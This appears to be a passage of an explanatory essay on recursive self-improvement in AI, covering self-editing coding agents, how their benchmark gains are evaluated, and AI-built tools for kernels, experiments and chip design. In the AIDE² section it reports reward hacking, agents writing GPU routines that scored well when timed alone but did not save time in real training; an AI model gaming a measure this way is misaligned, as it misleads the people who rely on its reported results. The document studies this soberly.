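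In some systems the agent edits its own code, and in others a separate coding agent, often with a stronger model, does the editing. Both approaches can produce a better harness, but only self-editing directly improves the agent that makes the edits.

### The first self-editing coding agents

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) traces self-modifying programs back to systems such as EURISKO, which in the early 1980s revised its own rules of thumb but relied on its user to throw out the bad ones. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its code only when it can prove mathematically that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for software as messy as a coding agent, so recent systems test each change instead.

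*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, an agent with access to its entire codebase. In each round, the best version so far looked through the archive of earlier versions and their results, chose an improvement and wrote it. Benchmark scores counted for half of a version's ranking, and cost and speed for a quarter each. SICA's score on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a peak of 53% over 15 rounds. Those rounds cost about $7,000 in model use.

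Many of SICA's improvements were tools. At first it could change a file only by overwriting all of it, so it soon wrote an editor that could replace parts of one. Later it wrote a program that finds where a piece of Python code is defined. Progress was uneven, with scores of 47% in round 9, 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14. Over the whole run, its score on contest-style programming problems rose from 65% to 71%. In a separate run on mathematics and science questions, it improved little. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the additions in that second run interrupted the reasoning of a model that already did well by itself.

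Jenny Zhang and colleagues' *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), or DGM, keeps a branching archive, so the search can return to an older version when the latest one yields no improvement. Its score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%, and one of its inventions was also a better file-editing tool. DGM tends to develop the highest-scoring versions, but Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026) that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Their system, HGM, therefore rates a version by its descendants' results. It beat earlier methods with less computing time. HGM ran a search on SWE-bench Verified with the small model GPT-5 mini. When the resulting agent ran on GPT-5, it matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark.

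*Meta-Harness*, which Lee and colleagues published in March 2026, uses an outside coding agent to rewrite another agent's entire harness. The outside agent can search the code and scores of earlier versions and the raw records of earlier attempts. Shah and Kathrotia report that the search stalled near its starting point when the editing agent saw only scores or short summaries, but made progress when it saw the full records. An editing agent that sees only a score of 30 out of 50, for example, can't tell that the agent it is editing keeps skipping the other machines' logs.

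### Why a higher score may not mean a better harness

The rise from 17% to 53% strongly suggests that the agent improved, but two other things can also raise a score during a search.

Extra attempts can raise an agent's score without any change to the harness, provided a program can recognise the successful attempt. If an agent has an even chance of solving a task, five independent attempts give it a 97% chance of solving it at least once. A harness search also makes many attempts at the same tasks, so a fair test is a matched-budget comparison, which gives the original agent just as many attempts.

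The other is selection. Suppose a search produces 20 harnesses, each with a 60% chance of solving any task, and scores each of them once on 50 tasks. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will typically score about 73%. A real search can also write rules that work only on those 50 tasks. Testing the winner on held-out tasks, which played no part in the search, removes both effects. Luck alone can't explain a rise as large as SICA's, though it could explain some of the swings between rounds. But Robeyns and colleagues measured the rise on the same 50 problems that guided the search.

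Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, ran both checks. They used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 with three models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. The starting harness had a single tool, for running terminal commands. They compared four ways to spend a budget of five attempts per task:

- Repeated sampling makes five independent attempts and picks one.
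- Sequential refinement shows the agent a summary of its last attempt before it tries again.
- Harness evolution runs all the tasks, revises one shared harness in the light of the results, and repeats.
- Task-specific harness changes revise the harness separately for each task, after each attempt at it.

In one version of the experiment, the agents had to judge their own work. In the other, they also learned whether each attempt had passed the benchmark's tests. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged across the three models.

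| Method | Without test feedback | With test feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial harness, no search | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Repeated sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Task-specific harness changes | 71.8 | 75.5 |

Without test feedback, harness evolution did slightly worse than leaving the harness alone. GPT-5.4's score fell the most, from 75.3 to 69.7. With feedback, harness evolution gained about two points, while repeated sampling gained more than fourteen.

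The second gap is less damaging than it looks. With test feedback, repeated sampling gets credit for a task if any of its five attempts passes, whereas the 69.7 measures how often a single attempt succeeds. When both methods are scored on five attempts, repeated sampling leads by only 82.0 to 79.0, though sequential refinement reaches 87.1. Repeated sampling with test feedback also works only if someone has already written tests for the task, whereas a better harness is meant to help with later tasks that may have no tests.

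The held-out experiment is therefore the more serious challenge. Wang and colleagues evolved a harness on 45 of the tasks, chose the best version using 10 others, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2 both before and after. One model gained 1.2 points, one stayed the same and one lost 1.4. With only 34 tasks, the experiment could easily miss a real gain of two or three points, but not one as large as SICA and DGM reported.

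Other teams have seen the same overfitting. Shah and Kathrotia describe a system called RRSI. Its creators found that an unrestricted search scored highest on its practice tasks but gained almost nothing on different benchmarks and more than doubled the tokens used per task. RRSI limits the size of each edit, rejects rules that apply to only one task and deletes unused code. Another system, ModularRSI, changes one part of the harness at a time, because editing everything at once produced a harness that did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

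Wang and colleagues tested only one method of shared harness evolution, for five rounds, on a benchmark where the models need only a terminal and a basic prompt for most of the tasks they can solve. Their results are strong evidence that earlier papers used weak comparisons, but much weaker evidence that no harness search can work.

### Large gains on unfamiliar games

In the second half of their paper, Wang and colleagues turned to long games, where they expected the harness to matter more. They used ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games with no instructions, in which a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares how many actions the agent and a person need. The agents had 2,000 actions and could either keep their harness fixed or change its memory, skills and tools as they played.

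| Model | Fixed harness | Memory can change | Whole harness can change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

With the same budget, changing the whole harness raised both models' scores by about 80%. The agents wrote tools for comparing successive screens and for recording how one state of a game leads to another. In one game, this raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score from 11.8 to 100.

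Scores rose by an average of 11% on five games from EdgeBench, a benchmark of long tasks with frequent feedback. The games include running a theme park and exploring a dungeon, and the agents had 12 hours for each. The agents started from Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had already engineered carefully for their own models. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 and GPT-5.4's from 45.9 to 49.8.

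These results pass the matched-budget test and show that agents can sometimes improve on a well-engineered harness. But the agents changed their harness for the game they were playing, much as Live-SWE-agent wrote a reader for library records in the middle of a job. The results support premise 2 for unfamiliar tasks with plenty of feedback. The experiment didn't test whether the changes would help in another game, so it leaves open whether an agent can accumulate improvements from one task to the next.

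The gains may also be temporary. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.0, has reached perfect scores on all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games using a hand-designed visual harness with a changing memory, so further changes to the harness can't raise those scores.

### AIDE²

Weco, which makes AI research agents, released AIDE² in July 2026 and described it in a September paper. Weco's claim that such a loop can outdo human engineers is the best known, and the design of AIDE² addresses most of the problems above.

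AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a measurable goal, such as training a more accurate model. It writes a series of improved versions until it has spent a fixed dollar budget, then submits one of them. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7. The research agents used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash because the system had to run them many times to grade each rewrite.

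Each research agent worked on three kinds of task: training machine-learning models, devising algorithms for contest-style problems and improving other agents' harnesses. While working, the agent saw only a public score. The outer loop graded it on private data, which made it harder to earn a good grade by exploiting the public score. A rewrite became the new starting point only if its private grade beat the best so far.

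In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that the main run took eight days without human intervention. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, of which the loop accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The company's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749 under the same conditions. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

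The most important changes were to how the research agent allocated its effort. The original always worked on its highest-scoring program, so nearly everything it wrote descended from one early draft. The final version, AIDE₈₅, divides its effort among five styles, from cautious edits to complete rewrites, according to how well each has done. Every five steps, it also continues its best program in a different style.

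The original agent also included its full history in its requests to the model for new or improved code, so the requests became longer and more expensive as the work went on. AIDE₈₅ sends a short summary instead, which made the typical request about 7 times shorter on one benchmark and about 50 times shorter on two others. The money saved can pay for more attempts.

Other changes did less. One rule, meant to stop the agent from choosing a program with a lucky score, changed none of its choices when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on the held-out runs. Another change repaired a scoring script that had failed every test case in a task whenever one failed. The repair was helpful, but part of the rise in the private grade may come from it and not from better research.

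The loop used the grade to choose the winner, so Srikanth and colleagues sought better evidence by comparing the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the search. AIDE₈₅ matched or beat the human-tuned agent on all four. Three involved familiar kinds of work. The fourth, improving a physics-based weather model, was unlike anything in the search and showed some of the largest gains, but it was a single task with three runs per agent. An earlier version, AIDE₄₇, did better than the final one on two of the four benchmarks, so more rounds didn't bring steady progress.

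The loop also seems to have reduced reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a measure without achieving what the measure stands for. The agents wrote faster GPU routines but could time them only in isolation. The researchers then put the routines into real training programs to see whether they still saved time. Reward hacking occurred in 55% of the 38 cases for the original agent, 39% for the human-tuned agent and 32% for AIDE₈₅, the final agent. The difference between the last two is about three cases.

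AIDE² does well on both tests that Wang and colleagues proposed. Every agent had the same limits on each task, and even the original agent spent its budget on repeated attempts, so extra attempts can't explain the difference. The gains also carried over to held-out tasks. The comparison leaves out the resources used in the eight-day search, but under the break-even rule this omission is reasonable if people then use the agent often enough.

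The comparison between eight days and two years is less reliable, because the human-tuned agent that served as the baseline also ran the outer loop and wrote the rewrites. It is fairer to say that people spent two years building a good improver, which then took eight days to find changes they had missed. Weco's staff also chose the tasks, prepared the private scores and set the budgets. Some of the two years presumably went into making the agent work with an existing product, as a production agent must. The discovered agents are complex, and Srikanth and colleagues don't know which of their parts matter.

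### The level of self-improvement that Weco claims

Weco grades self-improving systems on a scale. According to iCompaas, a Level 0 system can run the whole research loop on its own, but improves itself more slowly than human researchers would improve it. Weco puts the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel machines at this level. Level 1 requires a net benefit over human research. To show this, a system has to beat a strong human-made baseline, improve several times in a row and carry its gains over to other benchmarks, all on fixed budgets.

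The Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) points out in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* that Weco claims Level 1 for AIDE² and regards Levels 2 and 3 as unproven. In particular, Weco doesn't claim that the improved agent is better at making further improvements, since its one direct test of this was inconclusive. Wen (2026) similarly concludes in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of such systems, that they can keep useful changes and sometimes get better at producing them, but that no study has established reliably accelerating improvement.

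Even the Level 1 claim is limited to one kind of work, since all of AIDE²'s tasks had a numerical score that a program could compute. Beating human engineers at writing a harness for such tasks is a real achievement, but it doesn't show that the system could replace them at choosing what to work on.

### ELITE and the 60-task result

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, November 2026) reports that a system called ELITE raised a coding agent's score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, from 60.0% to 85.6%, measured on a fixed set of 60 tasks rather than the full benchmark. The 85.6% is an average of three runs with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

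ELITE is unusual because it skips step 4 of the loop and never scores a version on benchmark tasks during the search. The agent reads its own code, proposes seven improvements and builds each as a separate version of itself. Simple checks remove versions that don't run. The agent then reads the rest and writes a new version that combines the ideas that fit together. For example, the agent's terminal tool used to hang when a command printed 100,000 lines, and it never reported whether a command had failed. One version fixed the first problem and another fixed the second, so the combined version fixed both.

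For comparison, Ren and colleagues ran DGM and HGM from the same starting agent and let both use results on the 60 Pro tasks to guide their search. They then tested all the agents on parts of two other benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot (programming exercises in several languages).

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Cost and time of the search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
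| Initial agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | None |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | $45, 43 hours |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | $30, 16 hours |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | $8, 5 hours |

DGM and HGM gained more than 26 points on the tasks that guided them and almost nothing on other tasks, the pattern Wang and colleagues warned about. This conflicts with the original HGM paper, which reported strong transfer to other coding benchmarks. Five of ELITE's authors also worked on HGM, so a careless rerun is unlikely. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, HGM did transfer somewhat, gaining 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 8 on Polyglot. How well it transfers probably depends a good deal on the model and the starting agent.

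All three benchmarks are held-out tests for ELITE, so its gains of 9 and 5 points on the two besides Pro are encouraging. The 26-point gain on Pro is harder to interpret. In a run that Ren and colleagues analysed closely, the first accepted change raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and six of the seven separate versions behind that change scored between 76.7% and 83.3%. If almost any change adds about 20 points, the starting agent probably had a basic fault that many different changes could get around, or its 60% was partly bad luck.

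A better test starts from an agent that people have already refined. In a single run with Claude Opus 5.5, ELITE raised the scores of mini-swe-agent, an established open-source harness, from 71.7% to 83.3% on the Pro tasks, from 70% to 78% on SWE-bench Verified and from 72% to 78% on Polyglot. These gains are useful, though repeated runs might give a smaller average.

ELITE therefore passes the held-out test but not yet the matched-budget test. Its main comparisons are with other ways of evolving a harness, so they don't show how well the initial agent would do with several attempts per task. This matters because one of ELITE's changes had the agent review its finished work in a second pass, which uses more computation on every task.

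### A small experiment that passes both tests

Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, ran an experiment that included both checks. They used 20 bug-fixing tasks to develop and check harnesses for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and held out 40 others, half of them from a different software project. The starting harness was only 142 lines long and allowed the agent 12 turns per task.

| Harness | Held-out tasks solved | Tokens per task |
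| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting harness, one attempt | 2 of 40 | 114,800 |
| Starting harness, best of three attempts | 2 of 40 | 237,600 |
| Starting harness with self-written rules | 1 of 40 | 60,500 |
| Complete rewrite without checks | 17 of 40 | 451,600 |
| One part at a time, with checks | 16 of 40 | 46,700 |

Three attempts with the starting harness were no better than one, because the agent kept using up its turns rereading long files. Written rules didn't help either. After the first rule told the agent not to finish without a tested change, it finished without one twice as often on the project it hadn't seen. With code that shortened old outputs and prevented the agent from finishing without a tested change, it solved eight times as many tasks using fewer than half the tokens.

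When the search raised the turn limit from 12 to 18, the score jumped on the practice tasks but fell on the separate tasks used for checking, so the system rejected the change.

This is a clear success on both counts, but it started from a very poor harness, and a competent engineer would probably have found the same fixes. AIDE² is better evidence on whether a search can outdo engineers, because it had to beat an agent that professionals had spent years improving. The two results suggest that a harness search can produce real, reusable gains when it checks its changes on separate tasks and the old harness wastes much of the model's effort. There was much less to gain on Terminal-Bench, where a plain terminal was nearly enough.

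The improvements in the Google experiment also helped a model they were not made for. Shah and Kathrotia moved the finished harness, without further changes, to Gemini 4 Argon, a stronger model. Part of the new code was no longer necessary, because Argon already followed instructions well enough to avoid ending a task before it had changed anything. But under the old harness it still used up its turns rereading files, and it solved only 4 of the 40 tasks, compared with 15 under the new one.

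## Tools that AI systems build for AI research

A better harness helps any agent that runs in it. Agents can also build tools that directly speed up training runs and experiments. These tools matter more for the long route in premise 4, in which better tools allow the next model to be developed sooner.

These tools save time or computation in different ways. If an agent at the company from the crash example writes faster training code, the same chips can do more training in a day. If it repairs a fault, idle chips can be used again. An instrument, such as a program that charts what a model gets wrong, lets a researcher stop a hopeless experiment on its first day. An automated experiment loop tests ideas overnight. A better chip design allows more computation with the same electricity, but only after a factory has made the chip.

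### How an agent speeds up a GPU kernel

A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU, or on a similar chip such as Google's TPU, and performs one operation on thousands of arithmetic units at once. A typical operation is multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers). Training a language model mostly involves repeating a few such operations an enormous number of times, so even a small speedup in one kernel can save a lot of computing time.

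Much of the difficulty lies in moving numbers around. A GPU has a large, slow memory and a much smaller, faster one next to the arithmetic units. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices produces *n*² results, each of which needs *n* numbers from each matrix. A naive kernel fetches a number from the slow memory every time it is needed, making 2*n*³ fetches in total.

A better kernel uses tiling. It cuts the matrices into square tiles *t* numbers wide, copies a pair of tiles into the fast memory, and uses each number *t* times before fetching the next pair. This takes 2*n*³/*t* fetches. With *n* = 1,000 and *t* = 100, the total falls from 2 billion to 20 million.

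Larger tiles would save more, but they have to fit into the fast memory, and tiles that don't divide the matrix evenly leave part of the chip idle. The best size depends on the chip, the shape of the matrices and what else the kernel has to do. Engineers also use fusion, which joins two operations in one kernel so that the intermediate results don't have to be written to slow memory and read back. Fusion changes how much fast memory is left for tiles, so kernel engineering involves a lot of trial and error.

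An agent can do this trial and error by itself. It starts from a working kernel, writes a changed version, checks that both give the same results on random inputs, and times the new one on a real chip. It keeps the fastest correct version and tries again. This is much like the harness search, except that the agent compares running times instead of benchmark scores, and a test may take only seconds. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark cautions that kernel design is unusually suitable for AI because the results are so easy to check. Success with kernels is therefore weak evidence about research whose results take weeks to judge.

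### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

The AI laboratory Google DeepMind produced the first clear case of an AI speeding up the training of the models it ran on. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that used two of Google's Gemini models and improved code by trying changes and keeping the best ones.

An engineer gives AlphaEvolve a complete program, marks the parts it may change, and writes a function that scores each new version. The system keeps programs and their scores in a database. In each round, it shows a model several earlier programs with their results, and the model proposes an edit. Quick tests can reject bad candidates before the slower ones run. The system uses two models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is faster and lets it try many ideas, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro, which occasionally contributes a better one.

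In one task, AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing tile sizes in a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. Google's experts had already written one by hand. The researchers collected matrix shapes from the kernel's real users, used half to develop the new rule, and kept the other half to test it. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. The rule affects only how the kernel divides up the work, so it can't make the mathematics wrong.

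Speeding up this kernel by 23% cut training time by only 1%, which implies that the kernel took up about a twentieth of that time. A 1% cut shortens a 100-day training run by one day. The search also saved labour, since it took days where engineers had previously needed months.

Google put the rule into production, so a Gemini model helped to train later Gemini models. This is an example of the long route, but Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" and said the feedback loop took months. Ten such improvements in a row would shorten training by just under 10%.

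AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, where a machine that runs out of memory can leave its processors unused. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. The agent also made a kernel for attention, the central operation in language models, 32% faster. That kernel served a finished model, so the speedup reduced the cost of running the model but not of training it.

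### Larger gains on less polished code

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from a year later, describes the system as a core component of Google's infrastructure. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for managing a cache, a small store of data that a computer is likely to need again soon. Similar work had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest language-model-style networks and to improve the network's quality.

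Klarna probably gained so much more than Google because its training code had more room for improvement. Google employs specialists to tune the code that trains Gemini, which few companies can afford to do. If that explains the difference, AI-written training code will help most companies more than it helps the leading AI laboratories, although those laboratories build the AI systems that will make the next tools. Google DeepMind's update gave no new figure for Gemini's training, so the 1% from 2025 remains the clearest measurement.

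*KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that an agent at Meta that writes kernels for several kinds of chip achieved speed-ups of 1.5 to 2 times on production workloads and cut development time from weeks to hours. In one case, the agent fused a matrix multiplication with the step that rescales the results. An expert might well have thought of this, but would have needed a lot of experiments to find tile sizes that worked for all the matrix shapes in production.

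Gains are smaller for code that specialists have competed for years to speed up. *CUDA-L2* (2025) describes a language model trained specifically to write matrix-multiplication kernels for Nvidia's A100 chip. Across 1,000 configurations, its kernels were 11.4% faster than the best option found by an automatic search within Nvidia's own library. They were 22% faster than the standard routine in PyTorch, which many AI researchers use to write their experiments. The A100 dates from 2020, and kernels often need retuning for newer chips.

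OpenAI has reported larger gains on its own new chip, Jalapeño, which it designed for inference (running finished models). OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI-written code for selected parts of an open model, GPT-OSS, ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code by human experts. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also helped the team support three models it hadn't originally planned for, and all three were running well on the chip within two months.

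The human experts had not had long to learn the new chip, so their code was easier to beat than Nvidia's library. AI skill at this work is still useful, because every new chip starts with immature software, and agents could shorten the period before the chip reaches its full speed.

Apart from Klarna's, these figures describe single routines or workloads. The saving on a whole training run depends on how much of the run each routine takes up, as it did for Gemini. An agent can also produce a kernel that looks faster than it is, as AIDE²'s agents sometimes did.

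### From 3 times to 52 times

Most of these results come from different systems working on different code, so they are weak evidence of how fast models are improving. Anthropic provides better evidence by repeating the same test with each new model, which it describes in *When AI builds itself*. Claude receives code that trains a small language model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Clark gives the average speed-up for four models. The last column of the table shows what each speed-up would mean for a training job that originally took an hour.

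| Date | Model | Average speed-up | Time for a one-hour job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 2.9 times | 21 minutes |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5 times | 3 minutes 38 seconds |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 times | 2 minutes |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 52 times | 1 minute 9 seconds |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Claude went from somewhat below that level to far above it in eleven months. The goal, starting code and checks stayed the same throughout, so this is unusually clean evidence that models are getting better at one kind of tool-building.

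The size of the speed-up is less informative, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Anthropic warns against treating it as a speed-up of real training. The code runs only on CPUs, so it leaves out GPU kernels and the communication among thousands of chips, which cause many of the problems in large training runs. The human comparison also stops after a day, so it doesn't show what a specialist could achieve in a month.

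A company's main training program is unlikely to contain code that could be sped up 52-fold, so Google's 1% gain is a better guide to what one optimisation is worth there. But AI researchers also write many small experiments that they never optimise, and the test may resemble those more closely. If an agent can make such experiments several times faster for little money, researchers can run more of them on the same chips.

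The test also leaves out choosing what to speed up. An engineer first has to find out which part of a system is slow and whether fixing it is worth the disruption, but Claude gets both answers with the assignment.

### Automated experiment loops

An experiment loop is broader than a kernel search because it can change how a model learns as well as how fast the code runs. The agent edits the training code, trains a small model, and measures how well the model predicts text outside its training data. If the predictions improve, the agent keeps the change.

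Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a well-known example called autoresearch in March 2026. He left it running for about two days to improve nanochat, his program for training small chatbots. It found about 20 changes that improved the predictions of a 12-layer model.

Karpathy then tried the changes on a model with 24 layers. All of them still helped, and their benefits added up. Together they reduced the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, by about 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. On average, each change saved a little over half a percent. This resembles Hanson's account of good tools, in which progress comes from many small insights, except that one agent found all of these in a weekend's worth of computing.

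The transfer to the larger model matters most economically. Two days of searching saved about 13 minutes per training run, so if the search and the training used the same machine, it would take about 220 runs to recover the time. But an 11% saving on a 100-day run would be 11 days. An AI company could therefore search on small models and apply the changes to a large one, provided they still worked there. However, a 24-layer model that trains in two hours is tiny, and Karpathy's result doesn't extend to the models that companies sell.

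An Anthropic experiment shows why this condition is important. The company had a group of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The agents proposed ideas, tested them and shared their findings. A method scored 0% if the strong model only matched its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as it does when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week, while the agents reached 97% using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing. However, Anthropic found that the result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size it deploys, so even when agents do very well on a small version of a problem, people may still have to do most of the work of making the answer useful.

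When the Chinese AI company MiniMax released its model M2.7 in March 2026, it described M2.7 as its first model to participate deeply in its own evolution. The company said M2.7 could update its own memory and had written dozens of complex skills for use in reinforcement learning experiments. MiniMax then let the model improve the harness and the learning process based on the results.

This is the most literal case of an AI building tools for its own training. It comes from a product announcement, though, not an experiment that compared the same training with and without the skills. The poor results for self-written skills in SkillsBench are a reason for caution, but those agents used each new skill once. A team that runs hundreds of similar experiments has many more chances to correct a bad skill and to make up for the effort of writing a good one.

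### Repairs and debugging

Some of the largest time savings that companies report come from repairs. In one incident at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude changed one setting at a time on the running jobs until it found the cause, an obscure debugging flag. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this took about two hours and would normally have been two or three days' work.

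The saving in this case may go well beyond the engineer's time, because chips left idle by a fault cost nearly as much as chips in use. The amount saved depends on how many chips stood idle and whether engineers could have undone the upgrade in the meantime. Anthropic hasn't published either detail. The fix won't help much with the next incident unless someone saves the procedure as a tool or a skill.

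In April 2026 Claude also made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. (Programs use an API to send requests to a service, in this case presumably Claude.) The engineer in charge estimated the same work would have taken a person four years. That is about 1,000 working days, or a day and a quarter per fix, which seems plausible for bugs in other people's code.

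Without Claude, most of these errors would have stayed, because no company would have had an engineer spend four years fixing them. The benefit is therefore the value of removing the errors, not four years of saved work. Researchers whose agents send thousands of requests through an unreliable interface may notice the difference every day, but the effect on research speed could also be slight.

### Instruments for looking at runs and data

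The break-even rule implies that as code takes less effort to write, people will build many tools that were never worth an engineer's time. Anthropic reports that its staff use Claude to build exploratory tools that nobody would otherwise have made. In July 2025, the company had already described one team using Claude Code to build complete web applications for viewing training data and model performance during reinforcement learning.

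Such instruments can save a lot of computation when they reveal a problem early. Suppose a team runs ten week-long experiments, and a fault in the data will ruin four of them. If a new chart exposes the fault after one day, the team can stop those four runs and save 24 of the 70 days of computing. The team also avoids drawing a false conclusion from the bad runs, a benefit that is harder to measure and may be greater.

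OpenAI's researchers similarly had Codex monitor training runs, analyse data from them and clean up data sets, NBC reported in February 2026. That month OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". In March it judged that a newer model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, still fell short of a capable mid-career research engineer. Both statements can be true, because a model can do useful work, such as watching a training run all night, without an engineer's full range of skills.

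Evidence about instruments is much weaker than evidence about kernels, because researchers can time a kernel before and after a change, but nobody knows which mistakes a team would have made without a particular chart. More instruments also aren't always better. Anthropic says its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

### Chip design

Chip designers describe circuits in code, which software turns into a physical layout. An agent can therefore improve a circuit much as it would improve a kernel. It rewrites the code, checks that the new circuit computes the same results, and measures its size, speed and power use. A smaller circuit leaves room on the chip for more computing.

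In 2025 AlphaEvolve made a modest first contribution to the design of Google's TPU by removing some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. Novikov and colleagues mention that software used later in the design process independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip would probably have had it anyway. By May 2026 AlphaEvolve was a regular tool in TPU design. Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean said that one of its circuits, which he called counterintuitive, had gone into the next generation of the chip. Google DeepMind gave no figure for the benefit.

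In June, OpenAI (2026) announced that it and the chip company Broadcom had taken the Jalapeño chip from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. OpenAI credited its own models with speeding up parts of the work. In November, it published a more detailed account of the circuits. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports that the models' changes reduced the area of the logic in Jalapeño's vector unit by about 13% and in its matrix unit by about 10%. One new multiplier was about 15% smaller and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. Tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements.

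This is stronger evidence than the 2025 result because the circuits exist in silicon. The work began in early 2025, with models much weaker than today's. The savings apply to two units, though, and a chip also needs memory and networking.

The nine-month figure is harder to interpret. The nine months began with the first circuit code, according to ServeTheHome's (2026) report from the Hot Chips conference. Peddie, in *OpenAI's Jalapeño*, dates the start of the whole project to mid-2024 and tape-out to November 2025, about 16 months later. That is still fast for a first chip, but Broadcom's experience also contributed, and nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison.

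Working with AMD, OpenAI has since used the method to improve important parts of AMD's leading GPU by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. AMD's engineers had already optimised these parts heavily. According to OpenAI, the work took less than five months, when it would normally take about a year. AMD put some of the changes into designs that it recently sent for manufacture, and is keeping others for future versions.

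These chips would improve models only slowly and indirectly. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't design Jalapeño for training and still depends heavily on Nvidia for that. Cheaper inference could help research indirectly, since agents run on it and reinforcement learning requires models to generate a lot of text. But OpenAI planned to start deploying the chip only at the end of 2026, about a year after tape-out. Even if a model improved a circuit overnight, researchers would wait far longer for the chip than for a faster kernel.

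### Who chose the targets and wrote the tests

People set the overall target in all of these cases. The cases differ more in how people or programs checked the results and in whether the gain helped produce a later model.

| Case | Who chose the target | What checked the result | Did it help produce a later model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEvolve's tiling rule | Google's engineers | Their timing program, on matrix shapes held out from the search | Yes, Google used it to train Gemini |
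| Anthropic's speed test | Anthropic | Anthropic's fixed correctness checks and a timer | No, it only measures ability |
| Autoresearch | Karpathy | Prediction of unseen text, then Karpathy's own test on a larger model | Only small nanochat models, as far as is known |
| M2.7's skills | MiniMax, though the model may have chosen individual skills | Results of the training experiments | Yes, by MiniMax's account |
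| The 800 API fixes | Apparently the engineer in charge | The fall in the error rate | Unknown |
| The crashing training jobs | The engineer on the incident | Claude reproduced the crash and confirmed the fix | Probably, if any of the jobs led to a released model |
| Jalapeño's circuits | OpenAI's chip team | Design checks, then tests on the finished chip | Not yet |
| AMD's circuits | OpenAI and AMD | AMD's own validation | Not yet |

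Writing the test that scores an AI system's solutions can be a large part of the work. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to speed up computing on encrypted data. The process still begins with a person supplying instructions, starting code and a scoring program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve in mathematics spent many months discovering the hidden constraints in their problems and working out which scores would guide it to valid solutions.

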